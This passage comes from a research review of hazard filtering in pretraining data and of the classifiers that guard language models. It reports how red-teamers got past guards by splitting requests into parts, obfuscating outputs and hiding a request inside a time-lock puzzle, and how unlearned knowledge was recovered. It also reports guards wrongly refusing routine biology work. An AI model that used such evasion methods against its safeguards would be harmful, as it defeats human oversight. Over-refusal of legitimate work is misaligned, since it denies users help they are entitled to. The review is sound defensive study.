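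Chen and colleagues compared several ways of finding weapons-related documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, scored 0.96. A fine-tuned model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 0.94 on the same test, and needed little enough compute to scan a whole pretraining corpus.

Rathi and Radford found something similar in medicine. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose text model with 395 million weights, scored 0.812 at labelling individual tokens as medical or not. A purpose-built model with 224 million weights scored 0.894 on the same task and 0.941 at labelling whole documents. Making the purpose-built model nearly four times larger had raised its token score by only about two points. Pretraining it on much more medical text made almost no difference, which suggests that recognising medical text takes little medical knowledge.

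A keyword list can catch most hazardous documents, but it also flags many harmless ones. The list that O'Brien and colleagues used had a recall of 98 per cent on their test documents. Its precision was only 58 per cent, and it fell to 44 per cent when they added ordinary web pages to the test. A developer can tolerate that in a pretraining filter, because a false positive only removes some training text. An output classifier with the same precision would be wrong about half the times it blocked an output, and each mistake would deny a user a harmless answer.

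The tests behind the high F1 scores were also easier than a guard's job. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write them. The harmful ones answered questions from the WMDP exam, and the harmless ones answered MMLU questions in chemistry and biology. The guards built by Sharma and colleagues wrongly flagged only 1.50 per cent of MMLU chemistry questions. A score of 0.94 therefore shows that a small model can separate dangerous science from fairly ordinary science, but not how well it would classify graduate-level text.

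Recognising a text's subject is easier than judging danger within that subject, because the evidence is spread through the text. A medical article contains dozens of medical words, so a classifier can misread several and still get the answer right. Judging danger may depend on a single detail, on whether that detail is correct, or on how two steps fit together. Rathi and Radford saw a mild version of this difference in probes trained on their filtered models. The probes told medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

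Stronger models also have trouble judging whether text is dangerous. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to grade jailbreak answers against a list of expected details, and report that it had difficulty telling harmless knowledge from information that someone could act on. This is roughly the distinction between crude and sophisticated text. A small classifier that has to make it faces a harder task than any of these F1 scores measure.

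### What the filter failed to recognise

A filtered generator's remaining knowledge of the dangerous subject comes mostly from text that the filter let through, so it is skewed towards material the filter is bad at spotting. If the developer trains the guard on the same labels as the filter, the guard may fail to recognise the same material.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a filter misses 100 of 1,000 dangerous documents and that a guard misses 10 per cent of a random sample of such text. The guard will miss about 10 of the 100 that got past the filter if its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, and all 100 if it makes the same mistakes. Its published miss rate would be 10 per cent in both cases.

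The filter and the guard could realistically share mistakes, since Chen and colleagues took their filter from the same family of classifiers that Sharma and colleagues use as guards. O'Brien and colleagues describe a likely source of such mistakes. Their labelled examples came almost entirely from scientific papers, whereas the same knowledge can appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. To compensate, they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms and added labels for about 75,000 web documents. Their 98 per cent recall therefore applies only to the kinds of text they thought to include. If, for illustration, one in a hundred of the 410 million documents in their main corpus had been on the subject, a 2 per cent miss rate would have left about 82,000 of them in place. But their strongly filtered model scored at chance on the cloze test, so the leftovers may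 matter little at that size.

Nobody appears to have measured how often a hazard filter and a guard make the same mistakes, but studies of other models suggest that overlap is common. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found positively correlated errors in every comparison of different models trained on the same data, including text classifiers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Agreement was higher between models with the same architecture and between more accurate models, so improving the guard would not necessarily make its mistakes more independent of the filter's.

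*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the 90.5 per cent of the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The last figure is mildly encouraging for layered defences, which don't rely on a majority vote, because dangerous text gets through only if both the filter and the guard miss it. But two classifiers trained on the same labels are likely to share more errors than 15 separately built models do.

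Rathi and Radford ran the most relevant experiment, although they were studying filters. They trained a weak classifier, used it to label fresh text, and trained a much larger classifier on those labels. The larger classifier overcame the weak one's mistakes when the labels covered single tokens, but did consistently worse than the weak one when they covered whole documents. A guard trained on a document filter's labels might likewise miss what the filter misses, even if the guard were larger.

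One remedy is to use different classifiers for the two jobs. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models, points out that a classifier that misses something in a live system will also miss it during development. It suggests using a larger, slower model for offline work, for example one with 27 billion weights alongside a live guard with 1 billion. Step 5 needs this split, with a strong filter removing what a small guard could not catch. The only published attempt at something like it, the failed second check by Chen and colleagues, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They suspect it failed because real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones on which Sonnet had scored best.

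Two things could make the problem less serious for a guard. First, a filter may miss a dangerous passage because it sits inside a long, harmless document, but the generator's answer would present the same material directly, where a guard could detect it. Second, the developer can train the guard on other labeled data, including the generator's own answers. To test how serious the problem is, the developer can find the questions on the dangerous subject that the filtered generator still answers correctly, then measure the guard's miss rate on those answers alone.

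### Whether more checking removes the remainder

If a small guard leaves some dangerous output, an operator could try to make up for it by checking more often. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested a version of this idea. Their "filters" act on a finished model's answers and have nothing to do with pretraining data. Each one queries the generator up to a fixed number of times per prompt and passes on the answer that looks safest. The team ran them on prompts about cybersecurity and on a public set of unsafe requests. These are the harmful-output rates for the simplest filter, which ranks answers by a keyword score:

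| Generator | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues conclude that harm falls with more filtering computation and then levels off above zero. The improvement slows, but harm is still falling in every row at 64 queries, so the figures don't establish a floor. Computation here means the number of queries, not the size of the classifier. The filter in the table used the same keyword score throughout, so the experiment cannot show how a larger or smaller guard would perform.

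The paper also argues for the floor mathematically, drawing on impossibility theorems of the kind discussed under *Why input guards still have to understand skilled requests*. The argument makes two assumptions about the generator. One is that safety training is *support-preserving*, meaning that any answer the pretrained model could give remains possible afterwards, if less likely:

*P*(*y* | *x*) > 0 implies *P*′(*y* | *x*) > 0

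Here *P* is the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x* before safety training, and *P*′ is the probability after it. The other assumption is that the model gives harmful answers a nonzero probability on at least some prompts.

Hazard filtering acts earlier than either assumption, because it changes *P* itself. Strictly speaking, the theorem still applies to a generator that never learned the material, because a language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some probability. Even a filtered generator could therefore produce an expert protocol by luck. The floor would still exist, but it could be far too low to matter, and the theorem gives no way to tell how low. The theorem also concerns filters that must pass on one of the generator's answers, so an output guard that can block an answer and return nothing is not bound in the same way.

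Dutt and colleagues suggest that closing the gap may require methods that change what a model can represent. Hazard filtering is one such method, but they tested no filtered generator. Their harm measure would make such a test hard to interpret, because a keyword rule labels an answer harmful when it contains things like step-by-step instructions or technical terms for attacks. A filtered generator that wrote fluent but useless instructions could score as badly as one whose instructions would work.

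## Guards that read the generator's own activations

Activation probes are very small classifiers that read a generator's activations instead of its text. They show that a guard can already be very small without filtering the generator's pretraining data, which leaves less room for filtering to shrink it. Filtering could also make probes worse, because they rely on the generator's knowledge.

### From activations to a score

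Each layer of a generator produces a list of activations for each token, and these depend on the context. For example, the activations for the word "culture" differ depending on whether the text is about museums or microbes. A probe adds a constant to a weighted sum of these activations. The total is called a logit, written *z*(*t*) for token *t*, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a positive logit gives a score above 0.5, on the "harmful" side.

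In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer into one long list, because probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through. They also averaged the logits of the latest 16 tokens before applying the sigmoid:

*p*(*t*) = σ( [*z*(*t*) + *z*(*t* − 1) + … + *z*(*t* − 15)] / 16 )

Averaging stops a single odd token from blocking an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The odd token alone would score above 0.99, but the average of the sixteen logits is −3.25, which gives a score of about 0.04. Sixteen tokens in a row with a modest logit of 2 would score 0.88. On live answers the team used a running average, which stores one number instead of sixteen.

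Such a probe is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe rated most harmful. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer.

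A probe on all layers of an open model with 27 billion weights needs an estimated 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Probes against separate guards

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared guards that need little compute with separate guard models of four sizes. All the guards were input guards, which see the same text as the generator and can therefore share its computation. Prompts also make up most of the tokens a deployed system processes.

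The team trained the guards on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to obtain information about biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 disguised questions, some of them disguised in ways that did not appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from human attackers who had obtained harmful answers from a Claude model. Many of the harmless test prompts resembled harmful ones. The team scored each guard by the share of harmful prompts it caught at false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent, giving extra weight to the low rates that a real service would need.

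They tried three kinds of probe. One averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Another scored every token, kept a moving average of the scores and took its highest value. The third added a question to the end of the prompt, asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information, and read the activations at the last token. They also tested a guard made by retraining only the generator's final layer to answer "harmful" or "not".

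| Guard | Extra computation, as a share of the generator's | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate guard, smallest | 0.6% | Better than the whole-prompt probe |
| Separate guard, small | 2% | Slightly below the two better probes |
| Separate guard, medium | 9% | Above all three probes |
| Separate guard, large | 25% | About equal to one retrained layer |
| Whole-prompt probe | 0.1% | Worst of all |
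| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the small and medium guards |
| Added-question probe | 3% | Between the small and medium guards |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the large guard |

The compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the details of its models confidential. According to the study's summary, the retrained layer outperformed the guard a quarter of the generator's size, but according to its results section, the two performed similarly. Retraining up to sixteen layers was not clearly better than retraining one. The whole-prompt probe probably failed because long prompts dilute the signal. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, 20 dangerous ones contribute only 1 per cent of the average.

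A guard that adds about a thousandth to the generator's computation can match a separate guard that adds a fiftieth, at least on a fixed set of prompts. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this comparison may favor the probes. The attackers were targeting other Claude models and did not know about these guards. Direct attacks on the probes might succeed more often, partly because a probe is built into the model the attackers are already manipulating. The small separate guards might also improve with more training data.

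The later *Constitutional Classifiers++* partly answers the first concern. Cunningham and colleagues built a system in which a probe checked every exchange and sent suspicious ones to a larger guard. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. The larger guard saw an exchange only if the probe's score passed a threshold, so any attack the probe missed beat the whole system. The result is therefore good evidence that the probe worked as a first check. It does not show how well a probe would do alone, because this one could use a low threshold and leave the larger guard to clear its false alarms. On a fixed set of earlier attacks, the probe alone nearly matched a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

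### What the probe borrows

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the guard with a retrained layer did no better than much smaller separate guards on prompts like those in its training data, but far better on unfamiliar test prompts. The researchers suggest that it generalises well because it is built on a larger model, which may help explain why such small guards work. A probe relies even more on the larger model, since it adds only a set of weights and takes everything else from the generator.

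*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, says that researchers first used probes to find out what information a model represents and in which layer. In that role, poor accuracy suggests that the model does not represent the information in a simple form. Likewise, if a generator has never learned to distinguish two kinds of biology, a probe used as a guard may have no difference to detect.

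The relevant learning seems to happen mostly in pretraining, the stage that hazard filtering changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes probes for harmful requests that researchers trained on base models, then applied to later versions of the same models. Across four model families, the probes ranked requests about as well on a chat version and on a version trained to imitate a reasoning model. Later training shifted the internal direction that the probes relied on, but not enough to make them ineffective.

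Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested directly whether missing data weakens a probe. They pretrained models with one billion weights on the same amount of clean web text, plus between 0 and 25 per cent text from 4chan, an unmoderated forum full of abuse. They trained probes on each model to recognise toxic statements. Probes on the model with the most 4chan text were more accurate than those on the clean model, by an average of only about one percentage point, but the gain was statistically significant. The number of highly accurate probes also grew.

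Their explanation is *entanglement*, the partial overlap between the directions a model uses for different concepts. The directions overlap because a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that the overlap was largest for patterns that were rare in the training data and fell sharply as they added examples. If weapons knowledge behaves the same way, a probe on a filtered generator would flag harmless related subjects along with the dangerous one, raising the false-positive rate on ordinary biology and chemistry, where probes already do poorly.

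Unlearning seems to leave a probe much more to read than filtering does. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that a small decoder trained on the internal layers of unlearned models recovered much of the supposedly removed content. The unlearning methods had mostly trained the output stage to ignore the knowledge, which remained in the layers below. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports a similar result for deception. After unlearning, a probe could still tell two contrasting kinds of prompt apart with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 99 per cent before. An unlearned generator would therefore probably support a good probe, but an attacker could try to recover the same surviving knowledge. Filtering removes that knowledge, so neither the probe nor the attacker can use it.

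### Probes on filtered models

In the most direct test, Rathi and Radford trained probes on every layer of their medical models to label single tokens as medical or non-medical, using about 2 million labelled tokens. Probes on the filtered models were only marginally worse than probes on the unfiltered ones. The gap was largest for small models filtered by token, and it closed as the models grew. On this evidence, filtering hardly damages a probe that only has to recognise the subject.

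The second test used a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease papers from medRxiv, a medical preprint site. Probes on the token-filtered models did substantially worse than probes on the unfiltered model. Probes on the document-filtered model did better than those on the token-filtered models, perhaps because the document-filtered model had retained more medical knowledge. But all the probes could tell either specialty from non-medical text about equally well.

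Rathi and Radford ran this second test only on their smallest models, which have 61 million weights. The gap on the easier task was also widest in small models, so the gap between specialties might also close in larger models. Even if that gap persisted, it would not settle the question for weapons, because telling two specialties apart is a different task from judging how dangerous a passage is, and probably an easier one.

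Rathi and Radford explain both results by a filtered model's ability to separate words it learned to predict from words it did not, which for most purposes is the same as separating non-medical from medical text. Neurology and infectious disease are both unfamiliar to the model, so unfamiliarity cannot be used to tell them apart. It doesn't help detect toxicity either, because insults mostly use ordinary words that the model has seen in other contexts. Rathi and Radford therefore see no conflict between their results and those of Li and colleagues.

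Weapons knowledge probably falls somewhere between the two cases. Some of its terms are rare enough that a thorough filter would remove almost every mention of them. But much of a dangerous procedure consists of ordinary laboratory words in a particular combination, and a filtered generator will have been trained on those words in the chemistry and biology text that its developer kept. A probe would then catch the rare terms but could miss the combination. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it.

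### Refusing what the model never learned

Refusal training also uses the same internal signal, because it teaches the generator to recognise a subject and decline. Rathi and Radford found, averaging over three training runs, that token removal roughly doubled refusals of held-out health questions, while document filtering led to refusals of general questions as well (described under *What a filtered model writes when asked for hazardous content*). A model trained with loss masking, the other token method, refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered baseline. This fits their explanation, since a masked model still reads medical words as context, which makes them less unfamiliar.

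The poor result for document filtering depends partly on how the model had to refuse. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained the models to produce a single special token instead of a written refusal. The document-filtered model then rarely refused general questions and did only slightly worse than the baseline on health questions. Token removal still did much better. A developer who filters by document could therefore get a usable refusal signal, though apparently no better than the signal from an unfiltered model.

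The task was also easy in that the model had to refuse every health question. A developer of a biology assistant would want it to refuse a few dangerous questions and answer many similar ones. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering doesn't give fine-grained control within the filtered subject, but argue that refusal doesn't need such control because the model only has to decline questions it cannot answer.

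That defence depends on how thorough the filter is. If some dangerous documents slip through, the generator learns from them and their vocabulary becomes familiar. A probe or refusal habit that relies on unfamiliar words would then be weakest on the dangerous knowledge the generator still has. It might also react to harmless unfamiliar text, such as a newly coined scientific term or a language that was rare in the training data. Both effects are conjectures that follow from the explanation.

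### Flagging a subject without grading its danger

Even on unfiltered generators, probes tend to recognise a dangerous subject more readily than a dangerous request. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on five open models using 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones. On new requests of the same broad kinds, the probes scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 per cent of the time.

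Schwarz then wrote a harder test with the help of language models. It had 70 pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in similar wording. One might ask for help deploying malicious software and the other for help analysing it after an attack. At thresholds carried over from the first test, the probes caught 94 to 100 per cent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the legitimate ones. Resetting the thresholds on the new pairs still left an average error of 23 to 33 per cent. More flexible classifiers trained on the same activations blocked fewer legitimate requests, but caught only 20 to 67 per cent of the harmful ones.

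This is a preprint by one independent researcher, who used synthetic requests and 200 training examples per probe, far fewer than Anthropic used. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found a milder version of the problem, in which probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

For a filtered generator, the most important result in *The Entanglement Wall* is that better training examples partly fixed the problem. When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, they recovered the distinction on all three models tested. The information was in the activations, but the first probes had not learned to use it. Better examples can therefore help a probe on an unfiltered generator. A filtered generator may no longer hold the distinction, in which case better examples would not help. The neurology result suggests this, but applying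 it to weapons requires extrapolating from small models to large ones and from specialties to degrees of danger. Training matched-pair probes on filtered and unfiltered versions of one generator would test this directly.

If the inference holds, the operator of a filtered generator has a guard that takes little compute but can detect little more than whether an answer is about the dangerous subject. Suppose the generator writes 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 concern the subject or closely related ones, and 10 of those break the rules. The probe flags all 1,000. If the operator refuses them all, 990 of the refusals are wrong, about 1 per cent of traffic. That may be acceptable for a general chatbot, but it would be a poor trade-off for a service whose customers are biologists.

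Otherwise the operator can pass the 1,000 flagged answers to a separate guard that has its own knowledge of the field. That guard can be large because it processes only 1 per cent of the traffic. It would also have to be good at the one judgement that the probe could not make, and filtering gives the operator no reason to shrink it unless crude text is easier to recognise.

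## Why input guards still have to understand skilled requests

Step 5 covers only the output guard. A trained chemist who means harm can ask a filtered generator the same question as an unfiltered one, so an input guard has to judge the same text either way. A developer who also wants a smaller input guard needs a separate reason.

Skilled requests are the hard cases for an input guard. Some are so technical that only a specialist can see what they are for. In others, the user asks indirectly or splits the request into several ordinary-looking questions. When Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders up to $15,000 to break their prototype guards, some participants split harmful tasks into parts that looked harmless.

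### Harm that only a specialist can see

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance, a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. A haircut here is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead someone about risk. A guard that can't interpret the term has no basis for flagging the request.

To build a guard that recognises specialist terms, the team collected 2,646 of them from finance, medicine and law and had a language model write harmful and harmless prompts around them. On test examples labelled by specialists, their guard scored an F1 of 0.933 on prompts, against 0.844 for WildGuard, a general-purpose guard. The gap was wider for answers, at up to 15.3 points, so output guards seem to need subject knowledge too. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, a question about arbitrage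 betting is labelled harmful partly because many betting sites forbid the practice, but a guard that allowed the question would not clearly be wrong. The test also doesn't cover biology or weapons.

People who build scientific safety tests also rely on specialists. To get reliable harm ratings for *SciHazard* (2026), researchers recruited PhD candidates from the matching fields to rate 173 risky scientific queries and the answers to them, with three raters per item.

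A guard gets much of its subject knowledge from its own pretraining. Sharma and colleagues built some input guards by having a language model complete a sentence about whether the conversation was harmful, and others by adding a new scoring layer to the model. Sentence completion worked better, especially for input guards. They suggest this is partly because it lets the guard use what it already knows about language and meaning.

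If that is right, a developer should be careful about which model it turns into a guard. Sharma and colleagues made theirs from their company's own smaller models. A developer that did the same after filtering the pretraining data for its whole model family would have a guard with the same gaps in knowledge as the generator. The guard could probably still recognise a request's subject, since Rathi and Radford found that this takes little specialist knowledge, but it might struggle to judge the request's purpose. The developer could instead keep an unfiltered model on its own servers to use as the guard.

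### Guards tested on expert biology

The most direct test of guards on such requests is *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a blog post by LatchBio, which makes software for biologists. It draws on the benchmark from *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include LatchBio staff. The benchmark's routine tasks come from published research. Its red-team tasks are fictional and look like ordinary work, but they hide a hazard in an attached data file.

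LatchBio ran six openly available guards three times on each of 40 routine and 33 red-team tasks, with the attached data pasted into the text, and took each guard's majority verdict. The counts below follow from the rates and rankings in LatchBio's post.

| Guard | Threats caught (of 33) | Routine tasks passed (of 40) | Correct (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| WildGuard | 11 | 29 | 40 |
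| Shieldstral, at its most accurate threshold | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Nemotron | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 29 | 37 |
| No guard at all | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The sixth guard, Qwen3Guard, refused 14 of the routine tasks. LatchBio puts the best score at 58 per cent and reports that most of the guards fail to beat a coin flip. A better comparison is with having no guard, which would get 40 of the 73 tasks right, or 55 per cent. Only Llama Guard 4 clearly beat that, and it did so by blocking 47 tasks. A guard that blocked 47 tasks at random would have caught about 21 of the threats, and Llama Guard 4 caught 25. (LatchBio also gives Nemotron a score of about 28 per cent, which doesn't fit the rates in the same post. Those imply 52 per cent.)

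The guards seem to have reacted to alarming words. The routine tasks they refused most often named a disease or a well-known hazard, and one was a study of malaria control. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons of mass destruction category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to real threats. Another guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, writes out its reasoning, which was more than twice as long on the threats it caught as on those it missed. But its reasoning was also longer on the routine tasks it wrongly refused than on those it allowed, so it is not clear that more reasoning helped it tell threats from routine tasks.

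LatchBio has an interest in these results, since its customers are biologists who lose time when a guard blocks their work. Only two of the tasks are public, for understandable reasons, so outsiders cannot check the rest. The test has 33 threats, so each one moves the catch rate by about 3 points. LatchBio also concedes that most of these guards were not built for biological reasoning, and a guard that only reads text is unlikely to find a hazard that appears when a data file is analysed. The test is decent evidence that general-purpose guards cannot judge expert biology, but it provides little evidence about a guard trained for the job, such as Anthropic's.

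Nobody seems to have repeated the test independently. The closest evidence comes from whole commercial systems, where a refusal may come from the generator or from the provider's guard. Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of generator and agent software on all 107 tasks in the benchmark. The systems refused between 7 and 74 per cent of routine tasks and between 1 and 62 per cent of tasks with a hidden hazard. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that they differed more in how cautious they were than in how well they could tell the two kinds apart. Most refusals came from the providers' guards. With GPT-5.5, for example, the guard blocked 40 per cent of routine tasks, and the generator declined another 4 per cent.

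*ABC-Bench* (2026) gives more encouraging results. One of its tasks concealed its purpose, which was to get around a biosecurity check. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 never did and the open-weight models rarely refused anything. Recent, capable models can evidently recognize some disguised requests. But if the generator's own knowledge of the subject helped it do so, hazard filtering could remove that ability, and the input guard would have to catch more of these requests. Both *ABC-Bench* and *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of 19 models on biological research prompts, measured refusals by models, not by separate guards.

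### How much the input guard contributes

Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the prompts from the bug-bounty programme against four set-ups to measure how much protection each layer of their prototype added. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained at least half as much relevant detail as a model without safeguards would normally give.

| Set-up | Attack success |
|---|---|
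| Generator without safety training | about 16% |
| Generator with harmlessness training | about 14% |
| The same, plus an input guard | 2% |
| The same, plus input and output guards | 0.5% |

Out of 1,000 such prompts, about 140 would succeed against the safety-trained generator alone. The input guard would stop about 120 of them, and the output guard would stop about 15 of the remaining 20.

The test shows that an output guard behind a good input guard stops few additional attacks, so weakening it adds little risk as long as the input guard stays strong. This supports using a smaller output guard even without filtering the pretraining data. The test doesn't show that the input guard is eight times as useful, because Sharma and colleagues give no figure for the output guard alone, and the output guard might also have stopped many of the attacks that the input guard stopped. Attacks that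 both would catch count toward whichever guard the researchers add first.

The 16 per cent baseline is also surprisingly low for a generator with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the guards, so prompts that got through could still fail to produce the answers the attackers wanted.

Larger input guards were also more robust to unfamiliar kinds of attack in the scaling tests described under *What an output classifier has to tell apart*. This robustness matters more for an input guard than for an output guard, because attackers write the prompt but can only influence the wording of the answer.

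### Guards that read the request and the answer together

Separate input and output guards have a weakness that neither can fix alone. For example, the reply "the second one, but use twice as much" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Cunningham and colleagues call the attacks that got past the older pair of guards reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. With some obfuscation attacks, nobody could interpret the answer without seeing the request, so no output guard of any size can judge it from the answer alone.

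The exchange guard that replaced the pair first checks the prompt alone, then uses the prompt as context to check the answer in batches of tokens as the generator writes it. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the exchange guard, roughly half the rate. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

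These counts are small enough that the difference could be luck. If the two systems had been equally robust, the exchange guard would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four by chance. The two later systems in the same study also judged answers beside their requests, and including them brings the total for this design to 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 queries. Chance would produce a result this favorable only about one time in twenty, which makes it a poor explanation. But the team also changed the guards, target questions, reward scheme and some of the generators between tests, so the design may not be the only cause. Attackers also took longer to break the exchange system. They found four ways to get all eight questions answered in the older system, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each, and one way in the exchange system, which took 100 hours.

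This design is awkward for step 5. In the older system, the input guard was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 and the output guard was a smaller model, so Anthropic had already shrunk the output guard without relying on a data filter. The exchange guard, which took over the output guard's job, was again a fine-tuned Haiku 3.5. Cunningham and colleagues found that their ordinary input guard worked well as the exchange guard without special training, so they used it directly. An output guard that has to read the request needs the same knowledge as the input guard, however crude the answers are. It also adds computation, as discussed in *Whether a smaller output guard is worth its risk*.

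Reading the request can also make the guard's task easier. A vague paragraph about a dangerous subject is hard to classify by itself, but much easier when it follows an openly hostile question. An exchange guard may therefore catch clumsy attackers even if it can't recognise the crude text alone, but a skilled request doesn't reveal the attacker's intent in this way.

Disguising a request also tends to make the generator less capable. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer a set of graduate-level science questions under two of the attacks. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent under one and 32.3 per cent under the other. The difference worries them because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. A filtered generator would start out less capable in the dangerous subject, though the attacks would presumably still weaken it further.

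### What a weaker guard cannot detect in principle

Better training may not be enough for a guard much weaker than its generator. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves several theorems about "prompt filters" and "output filters", which are guards, not methods of filtering pretraining data.

Their main theorem concerns input guards, and it makes four assumptions.

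- The guard runs much faster than the generator.
- It cannot see the generator's weights or internal workings when it judges a prompt.
- It has to let ordinary, harmless prompts through, and there are many different ones.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but that take a fixed, long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

Under these assumptions, at least one generator can be made to produce harmful answers with prompts that the guard cannot tell from ordinary ones.

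The proof uses a puzzle of the form

*s* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, with *n* = *p* × *q*

where *p* and *q* are secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Someone who knows only *n* has to start from *r* and square it *t* times in a row, keeping the remainder each time. With the toy values *r* = 2, *t* = 5 and *n* = 3 × 11 = 33, this gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. Someone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent: 2^5 is 32, which leaves 12 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 2^12 leaves 4 when divided by 33. The shortcut hardly helps with five squarings, but it saves an enormous amount of work with a billion.

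In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks ordinary. The generator has time to solve the puzzle and answers the hidden request. The guard doesn't have time, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one and must either pass both or block both.

The generator in this proof is contrived, since Ball and colleagues construct it to look for hidden puzzles. They accept this, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have led to real thefts. The proof may also require a wider gap in computing power between the generator and the guard than exists in practice. The formal version covers only guards whose running time stays below some fractional power of *t*. If that power were one half and the puzzle took a million steps, the theorem would cover only guards that run for far fewer than a thousand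 steps. It would not cover a guard with a tenth of the generator's computation.

Filtering hazardous data out of a generator's pretraining does not help the guard detect a hidden request, because that part of the proof does not depend on what the generator knows. But the theorem shows only that the altered generator responds to the hidden request much as the original would respond to the same request made openly. If the original never learned the subject, the hidden request would produce a similarly crude answer, so filtering makes the guard's failure less dangerous. An attacker might try to hide the missing knowledge in the prompt as well. The main theorem allows only a very short hidden message, but a variant in which the attacker and generator share a secret key allows much longer ones.

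Another theorem covers exchange guards, which read the answer together with the prompt, and it holds even if the guard uses more computation than the generator. But it measures harm by a hypothetical judge that neither the generator nor the guard can consult, and the proof constructs this judge to decode answers that the guard cannot. This measure may suit a business plan whose damage shows only after someone carries it out. It suits weapons instructions less well, because they help only a user who can understand them, and a guard with enough expertise could understand them too. Again, the formal statement ties the harm in the disguised answer to the harm in what the original generator would write openly, so the theorem largely does not apply to a generator that lacks hazardous knowledge.

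Activation probes fall outside these theorems because they read the generator's internal state. In the puzzle example, the generator has to unlock the request before answering it, and a probe could in principle read the result. Ball and colleagues conclude that guards without access to the generator's internals cannot guarantee safety. Filtering may weaken probes, however, because the generator's internal state may then represent the dangerous subject in less detail, as the results on medical specialties suggested.

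### When missing a request matters less

A fair objection is that input guards may not need to understand skilled requests, because missing a dangerous request does little damage if the generator cannot answer it.

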